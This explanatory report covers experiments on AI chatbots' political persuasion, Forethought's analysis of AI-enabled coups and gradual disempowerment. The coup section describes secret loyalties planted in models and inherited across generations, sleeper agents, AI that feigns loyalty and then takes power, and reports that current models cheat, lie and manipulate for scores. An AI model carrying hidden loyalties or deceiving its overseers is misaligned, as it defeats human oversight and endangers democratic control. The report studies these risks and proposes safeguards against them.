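| Canada | 1,530 | Voters opposed to the chatbot's candidate | about 10 |
| Poland | 2,118 | Voters opposed to the chatbot's candidate | about 10 |

The larger American figure is roughly four times the effect of the traditional ads that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. The American shifts may be smaller than the others because most voters had made up their minds about Trump years earlier, though the experiments didn't test this. That explanation would fit a result from Massachusetts, where the effect reached double digits on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject few people have fixed views on.

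About a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy rather than personality, and when they gave specific evidence. They were also better at winning over opponents than at strengthening existing support. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although both were told to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may have more information that supports one side.

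### How the picture changed

Earlier trials had found smaller effects, mostly from single messages. In the studies that Summerfield and colleagues reviewed in 2024, texts by GPT-3 raised support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by 2 to 4 points, and comparisons with human writers gave mixed results. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that AI-written messages shifted views even on subjects as divisive as an assault weapons ban. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The much larger *Science* study, which used newer models, did find a clear gain from conversation.

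Experiments since then have mostly confirmed that newer chatbots persuade better. Joshua Kalla of Yale and his co-authors had earlier found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as real campaign ads. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with newer models as part of two experiments on 19,145 people. A human advocate's video raised the share of people who favoured in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Some of the gap may come from the extra time people spent with the chatbots, which typically wrote about 600 words, while the video lasted a minute at most. Chen, Kalla and Le also found that the instruction to use facts made some companies' models more persuasive but GPT-4.1 less so, which means the *Science* study's finding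 doesn't hold for every model.

Chatbots now also beat skilled people at written persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics and paid them to prepare. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write replies of about 50 words and wait a minute and a half before sending them, which cut the claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. The AI's advantage apparently comes from how much it can say in the time available.

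When the team contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A conversation in the spring would therefore do little for a candidate in November unless the campaign repeated it, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

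Changing an opinion is also different from getting somebody to act. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Talking with a persuasive chatbot raised signing by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing minds but the worst of eight at getting people to sign. Opinions moved mostly among people who had opposed the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. This suggests that chatbots could help campaigns get supporters to vote as well as convert opponents. But signing a petition online takes a minute, and the study didn't test turnout.

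### From a conversation to an election result

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts it. Experiments mainly measure the second step, since everyone in the treatment group is given a chatbot. A rough calculation can combine the two.

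The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. A generous estimate of the effect on an election treats each point as one voter in a hundred switching sides and assumes that 5 percent of all voters would hold such a conversation with a campaign's chatbot. Only the half or so of those voters who lean towards the opponent have a vote to switch, so about 0.1 percent of all votes would change hands (3.9 percent × 0.05 × 0.5). Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would move by twice as much, about 0.2 points. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 0.24 points, so a chatbot this successful would have come close to erasing his lead.

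The 5 percent is a guess, and the change in the margin is proportional to it. If only 1 percent of voters talk to the chatbot, the margin moves by 0.04 points, which matters only in a near tie. At 40 percent it moves by almost 1.6 points, more than six times Biden's lead in Georgia. No campaign could expect 40 percent of voters to debate its chatbot, but about that share of Americans in the AFP survey had used AI tools to look for election information. The company behind a popular assistant, or a government with power over that company, could reach them without a campaign. Looking up a fact takes much less time than a nine-minute argument, so the effect on each person would be smaller, and users or journalists might notice the slant. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the debater study, warn that persuasive AI could shift power to whoever builds and controls it, because developers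 can decide which positions their models will argue for.

Other assumptions lower the estimate. If the conversation takes place a month before the vote and only a third of the effect lasts, the 0.2 points become 0.07. If the other campaign reaches as many people with a chatbot that gains 1.5 points, the first campaign's net advantage falls from 0.2 to 0.12 points. Simon adds that people tend to discount messages from sources they distrust, and expects them to treat AI the same way. The calculation also leaves out turnout, where the petition results suggest a chatbot might have a larger effect.

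Evidence from real campaigns is still limited. According to press and company reports cited in the debater study, campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. AISI wrote in December 2025 that there was little evidence of anyone using such systems to persuade people maliciously on a large scale. The experiments described here all ran inside paid surveys, and none recorded how people voted.

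### AI personas and false majorities

A manipulator could avoid the problem of reach by sending AI to places where people already talk. UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) describes a warning that researchers published in *Science* in January 2026 about "swarms" of AI-controlled personas. Each persona would look like an ordinary user, with its own manner and opinions. The personas would join online communities, coordinate their posts and adjust them in real time to people's responses. Older bot networks posted the same text repeatedly, which made them easier to spot.

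The researchers worry most about what they call "synthetic consensus", the false impression that everyone agrees. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to believe, so a swarm could shift opinion without winning any argument. For instance, it might persuade members of a local group that all their neighbours had given up on a candidate.

The researchers call the threat from AI swarms largely theoretical. The persuasion experiments support it only indirectly, since they tested one chatbot talking with one person, and a persona in a busy group would rarely get nine minutes of anybody's attention. But there is demand for false majorities, as millions of fake comments on net neutrality showed in 2017, before chatbots could write convincing ones. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* lists two remedies from the article: looking for statistically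 unlikely agreement and reducing the rewards for fake engagement. The first could wrongly flag a genuine protest movement, which can also produce many similar posts in a short time.

### How people react to outreach from AI

Campaigns that use chatbots openly may lose trust. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a description of a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. The description varied at random in whether the contact came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and in whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade.

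People in both countries disliked open attempts to persuade them, and they also disliked the chatbot. In both countries, they rated AI outreach as less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and thought worse of the organisation behind it. The sixth measure, willingness to take part in the conversation, was not consistently lower for AI.

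These are reactions to an imagined encounter, and people may behave differently in a real one. Disapproval also doesn't make people immune to persuasion. Lin's participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the debater study that, in earlier research, labeling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. Rules that require campaigns to disclose their use of AI may therefore do more to damage the reputations of campaigns that use chatbots than to protect voters from persuasion. Campaigns that expect this damage have a reason to hide their use of AI, and the rules would then depend on someone catching them.

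### Correcting false beliefs

Chatbots' ability to change minds with facts can also help correct false beliefs. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which three rounds of conversation with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the US government plotted the attacks of 11 September 2001, by up to 20 percent, an effect that could last for two months. Simon cites other studies in which chatbots reduced worries about the HPV vaccine and increased support for action on climate change. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade people with economic misconceptions of the view that most academic economists hold, and it was less persuasive when people thought it politically biased. A chatbot that openly campaigned for one party might therefore become worse at correcting errors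 among the other party's voters.

Cheap persuasion could also help campaigners with little money. In another part of the debater study, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional fundraisers for donations to Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus to give or keep. Compared with a control group, people who talked with the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked with the fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. A small charity or local campaign that can't pay professional canvassers could use the same system, although the effect on giving had disappeared four and a half months later.

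People benefit from being persuaded by facts only if the facts are right, and the participants were poor judges of that. In the debater study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A government or developer that wants chatbots to inform voters would therefore have to check the chatbots' claims, because users' satisfaction is almost unrelated to whether those claims are true.

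## AI-enabled coups: an analysis of how a few people could seize a state

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group that relies on advanced AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider whether someone who controlled such AI could seize a state with few or no human helpers. They think a coup of this kind could happen even in an established democracy. They expect the most likely plotters to be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or government projects that build the most capable systems.

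Nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup, so the case for worrying about one rests on the history of ordinary coups, forecasts of AI progress and reasoning about what powerful people would do with obedient machines. Such a coup would need a plotter, unlike the slow loss of human influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes.

### Why a coup needs many people

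More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect the same of each other, so an officer considering a coup has to assume that most of the army would oppose him. Elsewhere, plotters often succeed by making their victory look inevitable, which discourages resistance.

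Holding power takes even more people than seizing it, because soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers can all refuse to cooperate. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball warns that AI could end rulers' dependence on this cooperation. He argues that if machines can supply force and data centres can supply revenue, rulers may no longer have to bargain with the population. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to advanced AI, but he writes that the views are his own.

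Plotters who must recruit people run the risk that somebody will refuse or warn the government. The argument depends only on that risk. It does not assume that people reliably refuse, and the 200 successful coups show that they often don't. Forethought identifies three ways in which AI could remove the risk.

### AI workforces loyal to one leader

A president has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but an AI developer largely determines through training whose orders a system follows and what it refuses. If an organisation replaces its staff with copies of one system that puts the leader's orders above the law, the leader gains a workforce that does not object. Forethought calls this "singular loyalty".

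The authors don't expect government AI to put a leader's orders above the law by default. They think engineers, legislators and the public will oppose it, and that military systems will get particular scrutiny. But leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, even if they never consider a coup. In the report's military scenario, tension with a rival power leads officials to buy robots that replace soldiers. The head of state argues that, as commander-in-chief, he should be able to command them. In the rush, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots will obey some of his illegal orders.

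In a second scenario, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and allows only minimal checks on whether its actions are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow the deployment. A third takes place inside an AI company, where managers reject ethical limits on an AI system that does engineering work because the limits would slow it down. The system then carries out any order that isn't illegal, which may include planting a hidden loyalty in the next model.

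These scenarios are the most believable in the report because they don't require anyone to be planning a coup when the key decision is made. But they depend on AI taking over whole jobs in armies and ministries, including deciding whether an order is lawful. If people still make that decision, they can refuse to carry out the order.

### Secret loyalties

Even if a state insists on AI that puts the law first, somebody could have built in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against the system's stated purpose. The system would do its official job well until that person or group gave it an order. Because an organisation may run thousands of copies of one model, tampering with that model once could compromise the organisation's whole AI workforce.

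Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", language models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Forethought regards the deception in current systems as basic and easy to discover. Training a prominent model this way would also take so much technical work that it would be very hard to hide from colleagues.

The authors expect both obstacles to weaken. More capable systems could hide a loyalty better, and once AI does the research, there may be no colleagues left to notice. Loyalties could also pass from one generation of models to the next. For example, a chief executive could replace the company's engineers with AI that obeys him and order it to make its successor secretly loyal. Each model would do the same to the next, until one designed systems for the army. Even careful testing by the army might not reveal the loyalty, because the tampering would have happened several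 generations earlier and the system can pass tests.

Whether this could work depends on whether auditors can get better at finding secret loyalties as fast as developers get better at hiding them. Forethought accepts that auditors might keep up, but worries more that they will have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or too little access to the model's internal workings and training data.

A plotter would also have reason to doubt current AI. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has lectured publicly on the risk that AI systems themselves take over. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says that today's training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. A developer who can't reliably train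 a model to be honest can't be sure of making it loyal either, let alone of passing that loyalty on to later generations of models. Forethought answers that a plotter might try anyway, with AI that only seems loyal. The coup could then succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

### Exclusive access

The third risk factor arises when a few people have much better AI than everyone else for designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. If everyone had these abilities, rival groups could hold each other back. This risk doesn't require AI in the army or the civil service.

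Forethought expects access to the best AI systems to narrow in two ways. First, fewer organisations will be able to build them, because training costs are rising, the first project to automate AI research may pull far ahead, and governments may merge developers into one national project. Second, fewer people within the remaining projects will be able to use them. Companies will restrict dangerous abilities for good safety reasons, but chief executives may exempt themselves, and heads of state can claim exemptions on national security grounds. Researchers need access today to do their work, but they could lose it once AI does that work instead.

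Some of this concentration already exists in hardware. Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. But control by three rival companies is still some way from control by one person. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. A company would have to grow larger than any that exists today before it could challenge a large state.

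The report's example of exclusive access is a slow takeover by an elected leader. A head of state brings all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. These systems help his party win by landslides, monitor the population and choose which opponents to prosecute. He then stages an attack on the country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature, and nobody is strong enough to stop him.

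This scenario is democratic backsliding aided by AI, and the election landslides are its least plausible step. In the largest experiments so far, a conversation with a chatbot moved opinions by several points, but most of the effect faded within months. No study has shown messages producing landslides. Selective prosecution and surveillance are more plausible, because governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit.

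### How many AI workers could one company run?

The scale of these advantages depends on the report's estimate that, by 2030, one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times as many as a full-time employee. Together, the copies could equal 5 to 50 billion full-time workers, in a world of about 8 billion people.

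This depends mostly on the assumption that AI will need no more computation than a human brain to do the same thinking. Nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, and estimates differ by orders of magnitude. If AI needed 100 times as much computation as a brain, the same chips would run 10 million to 100 million copies, which would do the work of 50 million to 500 million people.

The estimate also assumes that the project can pay for the chips and electricity and uses them all for its own purposes, whereas companies sell much of their computing capacity to customers. But a plotter wouldn't need all the capacity, since 1 percent of the smallest figure above is half a million workers.

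A billion copies also wouldn't do a billion people's worth of useful research, because research has to wait for experiments, materials and factories. This matters most for the report's claim that one project could contribute more thinking to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, since building a weapon takes more than thinking.

### One path from start to finish

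In one hypothetical scenario, all three risk factors combine. In 2030 the US government merges advanced AI development into a single effort, Project Prometheus, and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. The merger leaves no rival developers who could test his systems against their own.

Once the project has AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with systems that answer only to him, which removes anyone who might have refused or reported an order. As the systems approach superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of any person, he begins to fear that Pentagon officials will misuse them. An AI adviser that only he can consult proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him.

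Outside organisations test the systems and find nothing, because Prometheus is far ahead of them. The armed forces adopt its drones, tanks and communications. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state, and the generals can't override the machines.

In this scenario, the coup takes an afternoon, but the chance to prevent it had mostly passed by the time the last researchers left. Each decision up to then had a respectable reason, such as security or efficiency. The scenario also requires many things to go wrong in sequence, including armed forces depending on equipment that no independent body can inspect. Like any detailed scenario, it is unlikely to happen as described, but it is one of several that Forethought presents, and the overall risk is the sum of them all.

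### The estimate of 23 percent

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter that November, estimates a probability of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

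Most of the risk involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a government account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because a government can notice and stop a company that is becoming too powerful. The 2025 report puts more emphasis on company leaders, treating them as the main source of secret loyalties.

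The numbers are largely judgement. nonplus describes them as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model, and the model's inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can keep the guesses consistent with one another, but it adds no evidence. The ranges are wide, and few people are in a position to check the estimates, since *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post, attributes most work on the subject to three small groups, including Forethought and the writer's own.

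The 23 percent estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives with alignment solved. Someone who gives that an even chance would cut the figure to 11.5 percent, then have to add the risk in all the other cases. Davidson earlier put the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup at 10 percent over 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. The newer figure covers a longer period and a different event, which could happen without a coup if an autocracy overtook its rivals, so it doesn't show that the danger has doubled.

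### Does the danger need AI far beyond today's?

Forethought states that all three risk factors depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, and that the first two also depend on governments and armies adopting it widely. It argues for acting early because many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems plausible within five or ten years, and because rules take a long time to design.

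The forecast's claims about AI capabilities have become easier to believe. Christiano expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two, as it begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics, and thinks this could soon produce billions of agents better than the best people at almost everything. Adoption is slower because armies take years to buy equipment, and Forethought concedes that robots can't yet match people at every physical task.

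In another of the report's scenarios, the armed forces still consist of people, but most officers consult the same AI adviser. A group of senior officers hacks the adviser and has it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and is already succeeding. This would require officers to depend on one product, which could happen long before armies have robot soldiers.

### Would rivals, courts and armies stop it?

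Rival companies help protect against a coup while their AI systems are similarly capable, because they could audit each other's systems and an army could have one company's AI monitor another's. Forethought agrees that the risk is much higher with a single leading project, but sees a serious danger even with several, because an executive or official could misuse any one of them.

Courts and legislatures are slow, and they need officials and soldiers to carry out their decisions. In an article by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that checks that evolved over centuries to work at human speed will still work at AI speed. These checks can also weaken without AI, as the US legislature's power over the executive did in 2025.

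The strongest obstacle to such a coup is the rest of the armed forces. Forethought argues that a plotter needs only enough force to keep them from intervening. If one project's AI had designed most of a country's military systems, those systems might also share weaknesses that let an attacker disable many of them at once. A coup would be much harder in a country that kept human units and bought its systems from several suppliers.

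These protections work best against outsiders. A company that builds a private army has to fear its government, so nonplus rates the company routes low. A head of government already commands the institutions that would normally stop a plot, and a partnership with the leading AI company would remove another check.

### Could fear of a coup justify seizing power first?

Some of the report's plotters believe they are protecting their country. Reeves acts because he distrusts the Pentagon, and the officers who corrupt the AI adviser are convinced that civilian leaders will fatally compromise national security. Warnings about AI-enabled coups could strengthen such fears. A leader who believes that a rival is about to take power may decide that waiting is riskier than acting, and the rival may reason the same way.

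This does not justify striking first, because whoever does so becomes the unaccountable ruler everyone feared, acting on a suspicion nobody else can check. It is still worrying as a description of how people behave. Romania's annulled election showed that fear of manipulation can help overturn a vote, though in that case a court had to give its reasons in public.

Forethought's closest answer is that nobody knows today who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a self-interested reason to support strong protections now. Openness would help more directly, since a general who can inspect the AI company's systems has less reason to act on a rumour about them.

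Fear that an autocracy will get ahead also encourages democracies to combine their AI projects, while fear of a leader allied with one company is a reason to keep the projects separate. Forethought accepts that a single project could reduce racing between developers and make theft harder, but advises against one unless other risks make it necessary. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company, and favoured some form of joint oversight by elected governments. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which quotes him, objects that Amodei has already made the larger decision for everyone else about whether to build such AI at all.

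### The proposed safeguards

Forethought matches its main safeguards to the routes they would block.

| Route to a coup | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Military AI obeys one person | Spread command among many officers, or require several to approve an order, possibly with a court veto |
| Military AI has a secret loyalty | Use AI from several independent developers, and train AI to refuse to insert loyalties |
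| Someone hacks military AI | Use the best cyber AI to secure critical systems before releasing it widely |
| Someone secretly builds an armed force | Put weapons research, and factories that could switch to weapons, under government oversight |
| An elected leader dismantles the checks | Bar government AI from partisan work, and share strategic abilities widely |

Rules alone won't constrain someone who can retrain the system, so the report also proposes ways to enforce them. Independent auditors would search models for hidden objectives, with access to the training data and code. Companies would split development among separate teams and secure their systems against even their own senior executives. AI systems would alert independent people when somebody asked for help with a coup. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Davidson proposed handing work over to AI that follows the law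 and company rules and reports suspicious activity to several powerful people. He suggested that this has to be in place before progress becomes very fast.

The hardest rule to write is that AI should follow the law. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and AI systems need some way to choose between them. If they follow the intentions of whoever wrote their instructions, those people gain enormous power. If they defer to a committee or a supreme court, that body could stage the coup. If they interpret the text for themselves, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought has no complete solution, and recommends testing the systems on as many strange and disputed cases as people and AI can invent. It also suggests, more tentatively, that AI weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, and that people should keep an off-switch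 that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

A leader who wants power could remove the safeguards. Ball's title comes from James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" are enough against people who seek power, which applies here too. Forethought acknowledges the problem and offers two replies. First, some safeguards can't be changed without another party's consent, such as the terms on which a company sells AI to the government, though Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over such terms in 2026. Second, many people who would take power if it were easy would never work for years to get it, so removing easy opportunities could prevent most attempts. The second reply is plausible for an ambitious official but much weaker for a head of state who is already dismantling other checks.

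## Gradual disempowerment: what happens to democracy if states need citizens less

Citizens could lose control of a state without anyone plotting a coup, if companies, ministries and armies each replace people with AI for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed. Kulveit and colleagues described this possibility in January 2025 and called it gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

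Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people influence large institutions. People do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence as a side effect of institutions needing them, since soldiers and officials, for example, can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more than elections, and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it.

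States have needed citizens mainly for work, taxes and military service. Governments competing with their neighbours want educated workers and willing soldiers, which Kulveit and colleagues see as a main reason why states built schools and extended political rights. They think investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

AI could supply all of this instead, as Ball also warns, with taxes on AI profits replacing taxes on wages. AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it grew too large to control. If AI drafts and applies the law, fewer officials can soften a harsh rule, and ordinary people may no longer understand the rules at all. Elections could continue, but the government would lose less by disappointing voters.

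### How a loss in one place spreads

Companies have the most immediate reason to replace people, because a firm loses business if its rivals use cheaper and faster AI and it doesn't. People who expect AI to take over a profession also stop training for it, which gives employers another reason to automate. As wages shrink, households have less to spend. Consumer spending now makes up about 70 percent of US economic output, so companies mostly have to produce what people want. If AI companies bought mainly chips, electricity and land from one another, production would serve their needs instead.

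Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Ideas needed human followers to spread, which roughly limited how harmful they could be, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write and spread ideas without being harmed by them, so they could keep a destructive movement going. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to get more of their news, advice and company from AI. A state that could shape what these systems produce would find it easier to keep citizens from organising.

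Each loss makes the others more likely. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and a government that depends on their taxes has a reason to listen. Even a policy that makes up for one loss can worsen another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, nobody goes hungry, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, and ministers who can stop the payments have a power over them that they never had over wage earners.

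This could happen without anyone wanting it, even if every AI system involved did what its operator asked. Auditing the models for secret loyalties, a safeguard against coups, wouldn't help because there would be none to find. There would also be no single day on which citizens could see a takeover and resist it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho traces a similar path, driven by short-sighted adaptation rather than conspiracy. He deliberately examines a worst case that he considers unlikely.

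### What a strike would cost, before and after

A change in tax revenue alone could weaken citizens. In a made-up example, a country has 10 million workers and its government collects $200 billion a year. Workers pay $170 billion of that, or $17,000 each, in taxes on their wages and purchases. Five AI companies pay $10 billion in total, and other sources bring in the remaining $20 billion.

Twenty years later, workers pay only $30 billion, or $3,000 each, and the five companies pay $150 billion. Total revenue is the same. In both periods the government spends $12,000 a year on each worker, which it would save if that person left.

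| Event | Effect on the government's budget before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all workers strike for a month | Loses $7.1 billion | Loses $1.3 billion |
| A million workers emigrate | Loses $17 billion a year in tax, saves $12 billion in spending: $5 billion worse off | Loses $3 billion a year in tax, saves $12 billion in spending: $9 billion better off |
| One of the five AI companies leaves | Loses $2 billion a year | Loses $30 billion a year |

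The strike's cost falls from 3.5 percent of a year's revenue to 0.6 percent. The threat to emigrate changes more, because people who leave now save the government money. Meanwhile, a single AI company can threaten to take away 15 percent of revenue, ten times what a million workers pay in tax. Even a well-meaning finance minister might therefore answer the company's complaints first.

The example leaves out much of what makes strikes powerful. When nurses or train drivers stop work, wards close and trains stop running, which hurts the government long before it notices any lost tax revenue. Workers would lose that leverage only if AI and robots could also do those jobs.

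It also assumes that the government can collect the $150 billion, which Carvalho doubts. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, its payroll and its purchases. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and ran its household, it would have no sales to tax. He adds that governments outside the United States may struggle to tax American AI companies.

### The comparison with oil-rich states

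The closest real comparison is with what political scientists call rentier states, which depend more on income from a resource such as oil than on taxes from their people. The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that AI could have the same effect on governments as oil or minerals. Its examples include the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has trillions of dollars' worth of resources and where about 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Congo is a poor test, though, since colonial rule and war could explain much of its poverty.

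Researchers disagree about whether oil itself harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. But such a comparison can miss some differences between countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over time, some since the nineteenth century, and found that greater reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries from foreign companies and kept more of the profits.

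If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect on democracy depends on how much of the money reaches the rulers. A government that taxed AI companies heavily enough to live on the proceeds would resemble an oil state after the 1970s, but heavy taxation is also the usual proposal for protecting people who lose their jobs. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI by the token, the unit of text a model processes, accepts the comparison with rentier states and recommends passing the tax early, while governments still have a reason to look after citizens. An early tax would help only if citizens kept some control over how the government spent the revenue.

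Established democracies may also be more resistant than the oil research suggests. Norway was a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Much of the dispute is about whether oil helps dictators stay in power, and even if it does, that is weak evidence that it could bring down a working democracy. But an oil state still needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, and AI could remove that need too.

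### Did mass armies win people the vote?

In a popular version of Kulveit's argument about military service, rulers gave ordinary men rights because they needed them to fight. An opinion article in Logos Press, a Moldovan outlet, argues that people who fight, pay and suffer for a state will eventually ask what place they have in it. Some history fits this account. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, and to many women, in 1918, at the end of a war for which it had conscripted millions. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam.

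Other cases don't fit this pattern. Prussia conscripted men from 1814, yet between 1849 and 1918 it weighted their votes by how much tax they paid. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone as a result. Both still needed taxpayers and volunteers, so their experience doesn't fully show what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens.

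Fear of revolution is a rival explanation. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on how capitalism survives, cites research showing that extensions of the vote in Europe between 1820 and 1938 tracked signs of a revolutionary threat. Rulers could break a promise of higher spending once the threat had passed, but the vote was harder to take back. In the 1880s, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance while banning the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

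On this explanation, the size of the army matters less than whether the state can prevent a revolt, which AI surveillance could help it do. Carvalho's account of feudalism also shows that economic dependence alone isn't enough to give people a vote. Lords relied completely on peasants for food, but the peasants got only protection in return. A state's need for people gives them power when they can organise or leave.

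### Labour's share of income

A fall in labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits, would be one early sign that economies are starting to need workers less. In American businesses outside farming, that share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026).

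A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, stood at 49.6 percent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The three-point gap between the two figures comes from their different definitions, not from a fall in labour's share in a single quarter.

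Most of the decline in labor's share of income came before generative AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in November that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Kulveit and colleagues, using a different series, had described it in January 2025 as remarkably stable at around 60 percent. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and to companies moving well-paid factory jobs abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause.

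In *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (Texas Border Business, 2026), the economist Ray Perryman notes a steep further drop in labor's share of income since the beginning of 2025. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but doesn't rule out other causes. Perryman also points out that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of income goes to replacing worn-out equipment rather than to workers or owners, and fast-ageing computers push that up. After he allows for this and for taxes, the share going to profits, interest and rent has risen from about 17 percent in 2000 to 22.6 percent. Hourly pay rose 3.7 percent over the past year, but prices rose faster.

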